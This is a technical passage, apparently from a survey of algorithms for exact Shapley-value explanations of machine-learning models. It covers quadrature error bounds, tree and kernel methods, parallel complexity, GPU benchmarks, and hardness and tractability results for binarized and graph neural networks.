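The proof bounds the polynomial on an ellipse in the complex plane that surrounds the interval from 0 to 1 and extends $\delta$ beyond each end, because Gauss–Legendre quadrature is accurate for functions that stay moderate on such an ellipse. There, factor $j$ is at most $M_j + |u_j-a_j|\,\delta$ in absolute value, so the product is at most $\Pi_i e^{\Lambda_i\delta}$. A larger ellipse makes $\rho^{-2m}$ smaller but the exponential larger. The program finds the best $\rho$ for each $m$ and searches for the smallest $m$ that meets the tolerance. If no $m$ below $\lceil n/2\rceil$ does, it uses the exact rule.

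Suppose 1,000 features each have a factor of 0.9 when present and 1 when absent. Then $\Pi_i = 1$ and $\Lambda_i = 99.9$, and every Shapley value is about $-0.001$. The bound guarantees an error below $10^{-7}$ with 20 nodes (the best $\rho$ is about 2.1), while the exact rule needs 500 nodes. In general, the required number of nodes grows roughly as the square root of $\Lambda_i$.

The tolerance is absolute, so it has to suit the scale of the game's values. If the factors are 1.1 instead of 0.9, the Shapley values sum to about $2.5\times10^{41}$, and an error of $10^{-7}$ is far smaller than double precision can resolve.

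Mohammadi and colleagues checked the bound on four kinds of model with up to 1,000 features and a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. At 1,000 features, the bound required a median of 4 nodes for kernel regression, 24 for Poisson regression, 30 for naive Bayes and 43 for logistic regression on the odds scale. Comparison with the exact values showed that 14 nodes would have been enough for every input, so the bound is conservative. It covers only the quadrature error in exact arithmetic. Wei and Wei found that an earlier version lacked a factor of $\rho^2$, which the September 2026 version includes.

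Wei and Wei save work in another way, by using one player's value to estimate the others. In their game, $v(S) = 1-\prod_{j\in S}(1-p_j)$, two players' values differ by

$$\phi_k-\phi_i = (p_k-p_i)\int_0^1\prod_{j\neq i,k}(1-p_jt)\,dt.$$

After one value is computed by quadrature, short formulas with proven error bounds replace the integrals for the others. For the 100-player game, this takes 17,572 arithmetic operations instead of 29,800, and the largest error is $3.4\times10^{-7}$.

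### Models that are products or sums of products

Shapley values are additive, so the method also handles weighted sums of products. Mohammadi and colleagues list the following models.

| Model | Quantity explained | Factor of feature $j$ | Number of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with a log link | expected outcome, such as a count | $e^{\beta_jx_j}$ | 1 |
| Cox model | hazard relative to a baseline | $e^{\beta_jx_j}$ | 1 |
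| Logistic regression | odds | $e^{\beta_jx_j}$ | 1 |
| Naive Bayes | odds | ratio of the probabilities of $x_j$ in the two classes | 1 |
| Product-kernel model | prediction | similarity to a training point in feature $j$ | one per training point |
| Rules and tree ensembles | prediction | 1 if $x_j$ passes the rule's tests, 0 if not | one per rule |

A *log link* means that the logarithm of the expected outcome is a weighted sum of the features. A *Cox model*, common in medicine, describes the *hazard*, the rate at which an event such as death occurs among those who have not yet had it. For trees, the products are the rules for the leaves, and only the features on a leaf's path count towards the degree. It is therefore enough to use half as many quadrature nodes as there are different features on the longest path, however many features the model has.

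For interventional values on a data set, the program uses each row as a reference input and averages the results, as interventional TreeSHAP does. For $p$ products and $r$ rows, the work is of order $prnm$, and the parallel time is of order $\log n + \log(pr)$. Averaging each factor over the rows beforehand would divide the quadrature work by $r$, but it gives the same result in general only when the features are independent.

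Product kernels already had an exact method, PKeX-Shapley (2025), which uses a recursion whose running time grows as the square of the number of features, $n$. Its value function removes an absent feature from the kernel by setting that feature's factor to 1. This choice may not correspond to any reference input, and the Shapley values sum to the prediction minus the sum of the kernel coefficients. QuadraSHAP's work also grows as $n^2$ when it uses $\lceil n/2\rceil$ nodes. Its advantages over PKeX-Shapley are its short parallel time, the option of using fewer nodes, and support for background data.

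### Odds and probabilities

Logistic regression is in the table only because the output being explained is the odds, which equal $e^{\beta_0}$ times one factor per feature. The probability, odds/(1 + odds), does not factor this way because of the addition in the denominator. The reduction from number partitioning shows that Shapley values on the probability scale are #P-hard to compute.

When the odds are below 1, the probability equals the series

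$$\text{odds} - \text{odds}^2 + \text{odds}^3 - \cdots,$$

and each power of the odds is again a product. If the odds never exceed 1/10 on any input that the value function uses, six terms approximate the probability to within $10^{-7}$, and six product games give its Shapley values to the same accuracy. The hardness proof uses models whose odds are far above 1 on some inputs and far below 1 on others, where neither this series nor its counterpart in 1/odds converges throughout.

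Changing the scale can change the ranking of the features. Let the odds be $4^{x_1}2^{x_2}$, with independent features that equal 1 with probability 1/2 and 1/10. At $(1,1)$, the Shapley values are:

| Scale | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.693 | 0.624 |
| Odds | 2.325 | 2.925 |
| Probability | 0.129 | 0.098 |

Feature 2 ranks first only on the odds scale. Feature 1 has an average factor of 2.5, so learning that its factor is 4 multiplies the expected odds by 1.6. Feature 2 has an average factor of 1.1, so learning that its factor is 2 multiplies them by about 1.8. An analyst who switches to odds for speed is therefore explaining a different quantity, and the most important feature may change.

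### The integral for tensor trains

In a tensor train, each feature contributes a matrix instead of a number, but the same integral applies. Let $A_j$ be the matrix for feature $j$ when it is present and $\bar A_j$ the one when it is absent. If the distribution is also a train, these are the merged matrices from the previous section. Then

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 B_1(t)\cdots B_{i-1}(t)\,(A_i-\bar A_i)\,B_{i+1}(t)\cdots B_n(t)\,dt, \qquad B_j(t) = (1-t)\bar A_j+tA_j.$$

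Every $B_j$ is linear in $t$, so the integrand again has degree at most $n-1$ and $\lceil n/2\rceil$ nodes are enough. No matrix has to record the size of the coalition. For feature 1 of the running example, the integrand is

$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac{1-t}{2}&\tfrac{1+t}{2}\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac{1+t}{2}\\1\end{pmatrix} = \tfrac18\,(3+2t-t^2),$$

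which is the polynomial from before, multiplied out, with integral 11/24.

Mohammadi and colleagues present this extension as an improvement on the tensor-network method of Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, which evaluates the network at $n$ points and solves a Vandermonde system. Quadrature needs half as many points and avoids solving a linear system, which would amplify rounding errors. Storing logarithms works only for single numbers, so for matrices the program has to rescale the partial products and keep track of the scale.

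Replacing the counter greatly reduces the work. The table gives each method's approximate operation count, calculated rather than measured, for 100 independent features and a model of bond dimension 2.

| Method | Multiplications | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Weight train, dense matrices | $8\times10^{14}$ | 112 |
| Weight train, block by block | $8\times10^{10}$ | 63 |
| Counter, from left to right | $8\times10^6$ | 300 |
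| Lists of matrices by coalition size | $3\times10^6$ | 50 |
| Integral with 50 nodes and scans | $1.4\times10^5$ | 40 |

For a fixed bond dimension, the integral method has depth of order $\log n$. Marzouk and colleagues prove a depth of order $\log^2 n$, but the two bounds count different steps, so the smaller bound doesn't imply an improvement on their theorem.

### Arithmetic steps and Boolean gates

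The $O(\log n)$ bound for QuadraSHAP assumes that every operation on real numbers takes one step, including logarithms and exponentials, whereas the class NC2 is defined using gates that work on single bits. Floating-point hardware fits the arithmetic count well because its numbers have a fixed length, but it returns rounded answers. For exact answers, the length of the numbers matters because it can grow with each multiplication. The product of 100 factors with 10 bits each can have 1,000 bits.

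A running time of $O(\log n)$ arithmetic steps doesn't by itself put the problem in NC1, because multiplying two $b$-bit numbers takes a circuit of depth about $\log b$. A tree of such multiplications with $\log n$ levels has depth of order $\log^2$ in the input length. Translating the arithmetic algorithm gate by gate therefore leads to NC2, the class that already contains the problem for tensor trains.

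For product games with rational factors, Shapley values can be computed in logarithmic parallel time, by an argument that Mohammadi and colleagues don't make. It relies on known circuits of logarithmic depth that multiply many whole numbers at once. The coefficients of $\prod_{j\neq i}(a_j+u_jz)$ are the sums of the products over all coalitions of each size. A circuit can find them by clearing the denominators and setting $z$ to a large power of two, so that each coefficient occupies its own block of digits in the product. For example, if there are two features besides $i$, with absent factors of 1 and present factors of 2 and 3, the polynomial is $(1+2z)(1+3z)$. In decimal, with $z = 100$, it becomes $201\times301 = 60{,}501$, and the pairs of digits 6, 05 and 01 are the coefficients of $z^2$, $z$ and 1. Multiplying the coefficients by the Shapley weights and adding the results also takes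 logarithmic depth. Negative factors require a small correction, because they can produce negative coefficients, which borrow from neighbouring digits.

The same holds for weighted sums of polynomially many product games, so computing a decision tree's Shapley values from its rules is in NC1 when the features are independent and have rational probabilities. The factors $e^{\beta_jx_j}$ of a regression are generally irrational, so for those models a circuit can output the Shapley values only to a chosen number of digits.

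The argument doesn't extend to tensor trains, because matrices don't commute and no comparable circuits are known for long matrix products. Even for 3-by-3 matrices of whole numbers, it is an open question whether depth of order $\log n$ is enough.

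## Measured running times of exact algorithms on parallel hardware

Bounds on parallel depth assume a processor is free for every operation that is ready to run. Real machines have a fixed number of processors, lose time moving data, and round their results. Most published timings of exact Shapley algorithms on parallel hardware are for tree ensembles. Since 2026, there have also been timings for models with up to 396,065 features.

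### Tree paths on a graphics processor

A graphics processing unit (GPU) runs thousands of threads. Nvidia's GPUs run them in groups of 32, called *warps*, and all threads in a warp execute the same instruction at the same time. If some need a different instruction, the others wait. TreeSHAP is poorly suited to this because it moves down each tree recursively, along branches of different lengths.

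*GPUTreeShap* (Mitchell, Frank and Holmes, 2020) splits the computation by leaf, since the contributions of the leaves add up. The program lists every path from the root to a leaf and merges repeated tests of the same feature into one interval. A path with $D$ features gets about $D$ threads, which update the list of coalition sizes together, each reading its neighbour's entry directly. Each path needs order $D^2$ operations, which the threads complete in order $D$ steps, and different paths and rows can run at the same time.

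The threads for one path must be in the same warp, which limits tree depth to 32. Shorter paths can share a warp, and fitting them into as few warps as possible is a bin-packing problem. Packing raised the share of threads in use from between 9% and 39% to at least 88%. The packing method is P-complete, so a fast parallel version is unlikely, and the program runs it on the CPU once per model. This takes at most 1.7 seconds for 6.7 million paths.

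Mitchell and colleagues compared one Nvidia V100 GPU with 40 CPU cores running XGBoost, a library for boosted trees. They trained small, medium and large models (depths 3, 8 and 16) on four data sets: forest cover types, Californian house prices, images of clothing and census incomes. For 10,000 rows, the GPU was 13 to 19 times as fast on the medium and large models. The largest model took 51 seconds on the GPU and 930 seconds on the CPU cores. The small models gained little or nothing, because starting work on a GPU takes time. For the medium house-price model, the CPU was faster below about 180 rows. With a million rows, eight GPUs processed 1.2 million rows per second, nearly eight times the rate of one.

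For interactions between pairs of features, the speed-up reached a factor of 340. The large clothing model took about a minute for 200 rows instead of six hours. Much of this gain comes from a better algorithm, which skips pairs of features that never share a path. This replaces a factor of 784 (the number of features) in the running time with 16 (the tree depth), which alone could account for a speed-up of about 49. The house-price data have only eight features, so there are few pairs to skip, and the speed-up was 11 to 12 for the medium and large models. Mitchell and colleagues note that a CPU program might be able to use the same improvement.

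### Why an exact formula can return wrong values

The interpolation in Linear TreeSHAP magnifies rounding errors. The running example shows how. The interpolation for feature 1 recovered the polynomial $3/4 + 2z + z^2$ from its values 15/4, 35/4 and 63/4 at $z = 1, 2, 3$. Its constant coefficient is

$$3\cdot\tfrac{15}{4} - 3\cdot\tfrac{35}{4} + \tfrac{63}{4} = \tfrac34.$$

Large terms cancel and leave a small result. If each of the three values has an error of up to $\varepsilon$, the coefficient can be wrong by $7\varepsilon$. For the points $1, \dots, n$, the multipliers are binomial coefficients with alternating signs, and their absolute values sum to $2^n-1$. With 50 points this sum is about $10^{15}$. Double-precision numbers have a relative rounding error of about $10^{-16}$, so the error in the coefficient can be a tenth as large as the values. The coefficient is often far smaller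 than this error. Other real points give different multipliers, but the system's sensitivity to errors still grows exponentially with $n$.

Gauss–Legendre quadrature avoids this problem because its weights are positive and sum to 1, so an error of up to $\varepsilon$ in every value changes the integral by at most $\varepsilon$. For trees, the values are also accurate, because each factor $(1-t)+tq_j$ is positive and the rounding errors in a product of positive factors only add up.

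TreeGrad-Shap, an algorithm from *TreeGrad-Ranker*, uses this quadrature with half as many nodes as the tree's depth, and its running time is of the same order as Linear TreeSHAP's. In tests, Linear TreeSHAP's error was up to $10^{15}$ times larger than TreeGrad-Shap's. Double precision holds about 16 digits, so an increase of this size can leave nearly none of them correct. *TreeGrad-Ranker* attributes the error to the Vandermonde matrix. Replacing it with a better-conditioned matrix reduced the errors, but on deep trees some numbers then became too small to represent.

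TreeSHAP also becomes inaccurate on deep trees, although it doesn't interpolate. To isolate a feature's effect, it removes the feature from the list of coalition sizes by repeated subtraction. Each entry depends on the one before, so an early error spreads through the list and can grow. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) tested TreeSHAP and two newer algorithms on an artificial tree with known Shapley values. At a depth of about 50, the errors were around 1 and dominated the results. On a more realistic model trained on the NHANES health data set, different implementations ranked the top ten features in different orders.

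Mohammadi and colleagues tested random forests that classify texts. The forests output probabilities, so the Shapley values of a prediction must sum to a number between $-1$ and 1. The table shows how far the sums were from the correct total in forests of depth 100.

| Method | Largest error in the sum |
|---|---|
| TreeSHAP and Fast TreeSHAP | about $10^9$ |
| shapiq, a library for Shapley interactions | about $10^{30}$ |
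| Linear TreeSHAP | $10^{186}$ to $10^{271}$ |
| QuadraSHAP | at most $10^{-13}$ |

All these methods are exact in theory. The breakdown did not occur with a forest of depth 20, so users with shallow trees may never notice it. Checking the sum catches some errors with little compute, but it misses errors that cancel between features.

### Eight nodes for every tree

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) uses eight quadrature nodes regardless of tree depth. XGBoost returns Shapley values in single precision, which has about seven digits, so a quadrature error far below $10^{-7}$ would not be visible. The fixed number of nodes also suits the hardware, since one CPU instruction handles four nodes at once and the GPU version needs no bin packing.

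Eight nodes are exact for polynomials of degree up to 15, and so for paths with up to 16 different features. Ten of the twelve XGBoost models in the benchmark are within this limit. The other two have paths with up to 18 and 48 different features, so they are the only test of whether eight nodes are enough above the limit. On ten rows for each of these two models, the eight-node results agreed to within $2\times10^{-11}$ with those of TreeGrad-Shap, which used 12 and 26 nodes.

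Eight nodes are not enough for every tree, however. Suppose a tree predicts 1 if an input passes tests on 48 different features and 0 otherwise, and 99% of the training rows that reach each test pass it. For an input that would fail all 48 tests, every Shapley value is $-0.99^{48}/48$, or about $-0.01286$. The integrand is proportional to $(1-t)^{47}$, which falls so steeply near $t = 0$ that eight nodes give $-0.01262$, an error of 2%, far more than single precision would cause. Such an input is extreme in 48 features at once, which may be why the benchmark shows no sign of the problem.

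Wettenstein and colleagues timed their method for 1,000 rows on the same types of CPU and GPU that Mitchell and colleagues had used. On the CPU, it was 1.06 to 10.6 times as fast as TreeSHAP, with a median of 3.8. The largest gain was on the deepest trees, as expected, because the method's work per tree node doesn't grow with depth. On the GPU, it was 1.8 to 7 times as fast as GPUTreeShap on the eleven models that GPUTreeShap could handle. The table shows the times in seconds for the four large models.

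| Data | TreeSHAP, CPU | GPUTreeShap, GPU | Quadrature, CPU | Quadrature, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 7.84 | 1.62 | 1.31 | 0.60 |
| House prices | 29.03 | 8.39 | 7.68 | 2.71 |
| Forest cover | 0.178 | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0.019 |
| Clothing images | 51.80 | 14.14 | 5.64 | 2.43 |

On all four, the new algorithm runs faster on a CPU than the old one does on a GPU.

GPUTreeShap is only 3.5 to 4.9 times as fast as TreeSHAP in this table, compared with 13 to 19 times in the 2020 tests on medium and large models. The number of rows probably explains most of the difference. For the large house-price model, GPUTreeShap took 16.9 seconds for 10,000 rows in 2020 and 8.4 seconds for 1,000 rows in 2026. This comparison is rough because the two models are similar but not identical. It suggests that GPUTreeShap spent most of the 8.4 seconds on preparation that doesn't depend on the number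 of rows.

For interactions between pairs of features, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was 3.8 to 58 times as fast as TreeSHAP on the CPU, but on the GPU it was slower than GPUTreeShap on three of eleven models. On one of the three, the GPU probably spends most of its time writing the output. It took 4.0 seconds to explain 100 rows with a small clothing model and 4.5 seconds with a model that has 72 times as many leaves, so most of that time can't depend on the trees. With 784 features and ten classes, the result contains about 616 million numbers, or 2.5 gigabytes in single precision. The CPU finished the small model in 2.1 seconds, about half the GPU's time.

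According to Wettenstein and colleagues, XGBoost has replaced TreeSHAP with their CPU code, and the GPU code was still being added in May 2026. By September, Mohammadi and colleagues had confirmed that the GPU version of XGBoost 3.4.1 also uses the quadrature method. Users of the shap package benefit without changing their programs, because the package passes XGBoost models to XGBoost's own code to compute path-dependent values.

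### Thousands of features

Exact quadrature needs far more nodes for kernel or Cox models with thousands of features than for trees, so QuadraSHAP's error bound can save much more time on those models.

Mohammadi and colleagues first compared QuadraSHAP with PKeX-Shapley on product kernels. They trained kernel regressions on synthetic data with 50 to 5,000 features and explained 50 inputs for each number of features. At a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, QuadraSHAP needed five or six nodes. The table gives the median time per input in seconds.

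| Features | PKeX-Shapley, CPU | QuadraSHAP, CPU | QuadraSHAP, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.171 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 500 | 17.5 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 79.4 | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| 2,000 | over 300 | 0.119 | 0.036 |
| 5,000 | over 300 | 0.296 | 0.082 |

Both methods scale as predicted. PKeX-Shapley's running time grows by a factor of 102 between 50 and 500 features, close to the 100 expected from quadratic growth. QuadraSHAP's running time grows by a factor of 8 between 500 and 5,000 features, which is roughly linear, because the number of nodes hardly changes.

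In this comparison, though, QuadraSHAP used fewer than the 500 nodes that exact quadrature needs for 1,000 features, so its results were approximate. If its running time is proportional to the number of nodes, the exact version would take about 5 seconds on the CPU, which is still far less than 79 seconds but not a thousand times less. The measured errors, at most $3.4\times10^{-10}$ on the CPU and $3.4\times10^{-8}$ on the GPU, are too small to matter in most explanations.

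On text classifiers with 5,000 features, QuadraSHAP took 0.4 to 4.9 seconds per text on a GPU, while PKeX-Shapley finished none of the 100 texts within 300 seconds. Mohammadi and colleagues also ran two sampling methods, KernelSHAP and SamplingSHAP, on four of the classifiers, using interventional values and 1,000 samples per text. KernelSHAP's median error was 10% to 43% of a text's largest Shapley value, and SamplingSHAP's was 16% to 85%. More samples would reduce these errors, and 1,000 is a small number for 5,000 features. The sampling methods ran on a CPU, so comparing their accuracy with QuadraSHAP's is more informative than comparing their running times.

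The largest tests used two Cox models of patient survival, one with 54,675 features that measure gene activity and the other with 396,065 that measure chemical marks on DNA. Each explanation used 30 patients as background data. The tests ran in double precision on an Nvidia RTX 5090, and the times are averages over five explained patients.

| Features | Setting | Nodes | Seconds per explanation |
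|---|---|---|---|
| 54,675 | exact | 27,338 | 4.81 |
| 54,675 | tolerance $10^{-6}$ | 48–57 | 0.06 |
| 396,065 | exact | 198,033 | 311.10 |
| 396,065 | tolerance $10^{-6}$ | 41–53 | 0.36 |

The times with a tolerance include choosing the number of nodes. All the times exclude warm-up runs and the calculation of the nodes and weights. This calculation is trivial for 50 nodes but may not be for 198,033. A routine that finds the nodes as eigenvalues of a full matrix would need about 314 gigabytes just to store the matrix. A program can save the nodes and reuse them for other patients.

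For the larger model, results with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ differed from those with the exact setting by up to $1.75\times10^{-7}$. The largest difference was the same with a tolerance of 0.1, which needed 37 to 49 nodes. If quadrature caused the difference, extra nodes should have reduced it, so the cause is more likely rounding error, which the tolerance doesn't limit. In other tests by Mohammadi and colleagues, errors also stopped falling once rounding dominated, at around $10^{-16}$ for kernel regression and between $10^{-14}$ and $10^{-12}$ for models with larger products.

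### What a timed call includes

QuadraSHAP has a separate GPU program for trees, which Mohammadi and colleagues compared with XGBoost's Quadrature-TreeSHAP and with GPUTreeShap on an Nvidia RTX A6000. They used six synthetic models with trees of depth at most 24 and explained 1, 10 or 64 rows at a time. QuadraSHAP was faster than Quadrature-TreeSHAP in 17 of the 18 cases, by a factor of 5.5 on average, and faster than GPUTreeShap in all 18. The table shows three cases, with times in milliseconds for the whole batch.

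| Model | Rows | QuadraSHAP | Quadrature-TreeSHAP | GPUTreeShap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tree, 16,384 leaves | 10 | 1.95 | 121.79 | 22.31 |
| 1 tree, 4,096 leaves, 100 features | 64 | 3.16 | 14.44 | 8.01 |
| 32 trees, 128 leaves each, 100 features | 64 | 2.12 | 1.54 | 6.10 |

QuadraSHAP and Quadrature-TreeSHAP use essentially the same formula, so the differences in running time come from their implementations. QuadraSHAP prepares the trees once and keeps them on the GPU, and its timings exclude this preparation. XGBoost prepares and transfers the trees again during every call, and its timings include this work. QuadraSHAP was still five times as fast on average when both used eight quadrature nodes, so the number of nodes does not explain the difference.

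The timings are a good guide for a service that explains a few predictions at a time with a fixed model. They are a weaker guide to explaining a large data set in one call, where preparation takes a smaller share of the time. XGBoost also divides the work by row and tree, so a single tree with ten rows creates only ten tasks, and much of the GPU probably stays idle. That could explain why Quadrature-TreeSHAP is slower than GPUTreeShap in two rows of this table. It was faster for first-order values in all the tests by Wettenstein and colleagues, who explained 1,000 rows and used models with up to 10,000 trees.

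Each method's developers ran these benchmarks themselves. Both sets of results can be correct, but neither ranking holds for every batch size and model.

### Measured time and parallel depth

The measurements confirm several predictions about work. Explaining independent rows scales almost linearly with the number of GPUs, the quadratic method for kernels takes quadratic time, and quadrature gains most on deep trees. The depth of QuadraSHAP's algorithm grows with the logarithm of the number of features, but the measurements don't show running times that grow this way.

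In the exact Cox timings, going from 54,675 to 396,065 features increased the logarithm of the feature count by only 18%, but the number of feature-node pairs grew by a factor of 52 and the measured time by a factor of 65. The larger model has 78 billion such pairs for each background patient, and the GPU has about 22,000 cores, so each core must handle millions of pairs in turn. The running time therefore depends on the work divided by the number of processors, and the depth has almost no effect.

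Memory also limits how much can run at once. Storing one double-precision number for each of the 78 billion pairs would take about 630 gigabytes, but the GPU has only 32, so a program has to process the nodes in batches.

With a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, the number of nodes for the larger model falls by a factor of about 4,000, but the running time falls by a factor of only 860. For the smaller model, the factors are about 500 and 80. With so little arithmetic left, fixed overhead such as starting the GPU's work and choosing the number of nodes probably takes up much of the running time.

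The depth bounds also leave out the trade-off between speed and numerical precision. Many GPUs, including the RTX 5090, are much slower in double precision than in single. Single precision is usually accurate enough for an explanation, but not for determining whether a Shapley value is exactly zero.

There is no comparable evidence for tensor trains. Marzouk and colleagues report no running times for their NC2 algorithm. The QuadraSHAP experiments cover kernels, Cox models, a few other regressions and classifiers, and trees, but not the method's extension to tensor networks. A benchmark of the integral method for tensor trains would have to test its accuracy on long products of matrices, where rounding errors are harder to control than in products of single positive numbers.

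## Exact values, certified bounds and surrogates for neural networks

Neural networks generally lack the structure that exact algorithms can exploit in trees, kernels and Cox models, and exact Shapley values are #P-hard to compute even for a single sigmoid unit. Some methods restrict the network so that an exact algorithm is fast. Others compute an interval that must contain the Shapley value, or fit a simpler model to the network and explain that model exactly.

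### Hardness with a parameter

*Parameterized complexity* measures running time in terms of the input length $N$ and a second number $k$ that describes the instance, such as the number of layers.

- A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time $g(k)\cdot N^c$, where the exponent $c$ is the same for every $k$.
- A problem is in *XP* if some algorithm solves it in time $N^{g(k)}$. This is polynomial for each fixed $k$, but the exponent can grow with $k$.
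- A problem is *para-NP-hard* if it is NP-hard for some fixed $k$. Unless P = NP, no algorithm then solves it in time $N^{g(k)}$.

The first two differ greatly in practice. For $N = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, an algorithm that takes $2^kN^2$ steps needs about a billion, while one that takes $N^k$ steps needs $10^{30}$.

### Binarized neurons as counters

Marzouk and colleagues apply these classes to *binarized* neural networks, in which every weight and every activation is $+1$ or $-1$. A neuron with $n$ inputs multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and a bias $b$, and outputs $+1$ if the total is positive. Each product is $+1$ if the input agrees with its weight and $-1$ otherwise. If $c$ inputs agree, the total is $2c - n + b$. The neuron is therefore on exactly when

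$$c \ge R,$$

where $R$ is the smallest whole number above $(n-b)/2$. Binarized networks also rescale the total before taking its sign, but this only changes $R$, or makes the neuron count disagreements instead of agreements.

The running example, $x_1$ AND ($x_2$ OR $x_3$), is a binarized network with two hidden neurons. The first is on if at least two of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are true. The second is on if at least one of $x_1$, NOT $x_2$ and NOT $x_3$ is true, so it is off only for the input $(0,1,1)$. The output neuron is on only when both hidden neurons are on, which happens for $(1,1,0)$, $(1,0,1)$ and $(1,1,1)$.

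### Hard at constant depth

Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing Shapley values is para-NP-hard with network depth as the parameter, so fixing the number of layers does not make the problem easy. They turn a 3-CNF formula into a network with one hidden layer. Each clause gets a neuron with threshold 1 that takes the clause's three literals as input, and the output neuron is on exactly when all the clause neurons are on. The network computes the formula, so the number of solutions can be computed from its Shapley values.

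This construction connects each clause neuron to only three inputs, but no connection can be omitted when every weight must be $+1$ or $-1$. The result still holds with every connection present, by the following argument, which is not in the paper. Two neurons can force exactly half of all inputs to be 1, since one can require at least half to be 1 and the other at least half to be 0. Two more neurons can impose the same condition with the weights flipped on a small set $T$ of inputs. Together, the two conditions force exactly half of the inputs in $T$ to be 1.

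If $T$ has two members, one must be the negation of the other. Giving every input such a partner ensures that the condition on all inputs can always hold. If $T$ consists of $a$, $b$, $c$ and a helper input that equals 1, exactly one of $a$, $b$ and $c$ must be 1. Counting the assignments in which every triple in a list contains exactly one 1 is #P-hard. The network accepts twice as many input vectors as there are such assignments, because swapping all zeros and ones in each solution with helper 1 gives the solutions with helper 0.

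### Polynomial at fixed width

The width $W$ of a network is the largest number of neurons in a hidden layer. A program can compute the first hidden layer by reading the features one at a time and keeping a counter for each neuron. A counter can stop at $R$, since further agreements don't change the neuron's output. Each counter therefore takes at most $R+1$ values, so $W$ counters have at most $(R+1)^W$ joint states. A tensor train can store this joint state with a bond dimension of about $R^W$.

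In the running example, the first counter runs from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1. For the input $(1,0,1)$, the joint state goes from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, stays there, and ends at $(2,1)$. Both neurons have reached their thresholds, so the output is 1. For $(0,1,1)$, the final state is $(2,0)$ and the output is 0.

The network's output depends only on which neurons of the first layer are on. There are at most $2^W$ such patterns, and we can build a lookup table of the outputs by running the later layers once on each pattern. Combining this table with the counters completes the tensor train.

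Marzouk and colleagues also sketch a construction that works backwards from the output. A tensor first gives the network's output for each pattern of the last hidden layer. That layer's counters read the previous layer's activations, and their final joint state determines the pattern. Contracting the counters with the tensor gives a train that computes the output from the previous layer's activations. The next contraction replaces those activations with the counters that produce them, and so on until the train reads the features. The bond dimension doesn't multiply from layer to layer, because the new counters' final state fixes the pattern and the old train only has to supply one output for it. The total time is $R^W$ times a polynomial in the depth, the number of features and the number of values per feature. Contracting neighbouring layers in pairs takes a number of rounds proportional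 to the logarithm of the depth.

Computing exact interventional Shapley values for a tensor train takes polynomial time and is in NC2, so whether the method is practical depends on the size of $R^W$.

| Width $W$ | Threshold $R$ | $R^W$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 5 | about 9.8 million |
| 10 | 50 | about $9.8\times10^{16}$ |
| 64 | 50 | about $5.4\times10^{108}$ |

The computation is easy for the first network, whose three counters have $11^3 = 1{,}331$ joint states. With 100 independent binary features, the integral method with 50 nodes needs about 13 million multiplications for one pass through the features. The computation is infeasible for the last network, although a hidden layer of 64 neurons is small by current standards.

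Thresholds never need to exceed the number of inputs $n$, so $R^W$ is at most $n^W$. This puts the problem in XP when the width is the parameter. If the width and the threshold are both parameters, $R^W$ no longer depends on $n$, and the problem is FPT. In the third row, a neuron with a bias near zero has a threshold of about half its inputs, so going from 100 to 200 features doubles $R$ and multiplies $R^{10}$ by 1,024. In the second row, the threshold stays at 5, so $R^{10}$ does not change. Marzouk and colleagues mention that Jia and Rinard had earlier limited the thresholds during training to make networks easier to verify. A threshold close to $n$ takes as little computation as one close to 0, because the counter can track disagreements and stop after $n-R+1$ of them.

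The theorem covers only binarized networks. With arbitrary real weights, a counter would have to store a partial sum, and the number of possible sums can double with every feature. The lookup table shows that binarizing the first hidden layer is enough. The later layers can be of any type and width, as long as the program can run them once for each pattern of first-layer outputs.

### Graph neural networks and small neighbourhoods

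A *graph neural network* makes predictions about a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as links. In each layer, every node updates its list of numbers using those of its neighbours. After $L$ layers, a node's numbers depend only on the nodes within $L$ links of it.

Let the nodes be the players, and let an absent node stay in the graph with fixed reference features. If the network adds up the final numbers of all nodes and applies a linear function, the value function is a sum of small games:

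$$v(S) = \sum_j v_j(S\cap N_j),$$

where $N_j$ is the set of nodes within $L$ links of node $j$. By additivity, a node's Shapley value is the sum of its Shapley values in these games, and it gets zero in every game whose neighbourhood doesn't contain it. In a ring of 100 nodes with two layers, each neighbourhood has five nodes. The program needs $100\times2^5 = 3{,}200$ coalition values instead of $2^{100}$.

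In 2025, Muschalik and colleagues used this locality to compute Shapley values and interactions exactly for graph neural networks. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) lists the method among those that depend on a restricted architecture. The number of coalitions grows exponentially with the size of the largest neighbourhood, so one node with 60 neighbours already leads to $2^{61}$ coalitions. The output must also be linear in the sum. If the network applies a sigmoid at the end, the decomposition holds for the log-odds but not for the probability.

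### Bounds from a network verifier

Boetius and colleagues introduce VeriSHAP, a method that accepts ordinary networks. It uses a technique from *neural network verification*, which proves statements about a network's output for all inputs in a given range. The simplest version is *interval bound propagation*, which starts with a lower and an upper limit for each input and computes limits for each layer in turn. The lower limit of a weighted sum is computed from the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights.

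To apply this to coalitions, VeriSHAP represents each one as a *mask*, a list with a 1 for every present feature and a 0 for every absent one. It then lets each entry take any value from 0 to 1. The limits on the output hold for this whole range, so they also hold for all coalitions.

The algorithm groups coalitions into *branches*. A branch fixes some features as present and some as absent and leaves the others undecided. Suppose it decides $s$ features besides $i$, of which $r$ are present. The total Shapley weight of its coalitions is the probability that the $r$ features arrive before $i$ and the other $s-r$ after it:

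$$\Lambda = \frac{r!\,(s-r)!}{(s+1)!}.$$

Bound propagation gives limits on the change in value when $i$ joins any coalition in the branch. Multiplying these limits by $\Lambda$ and summing over the branches gives lower and upper bounds on $\phi_i$. If the bounds are too far apart, the algorithm splits a branch by fixing whether one more feature is in the coalition.

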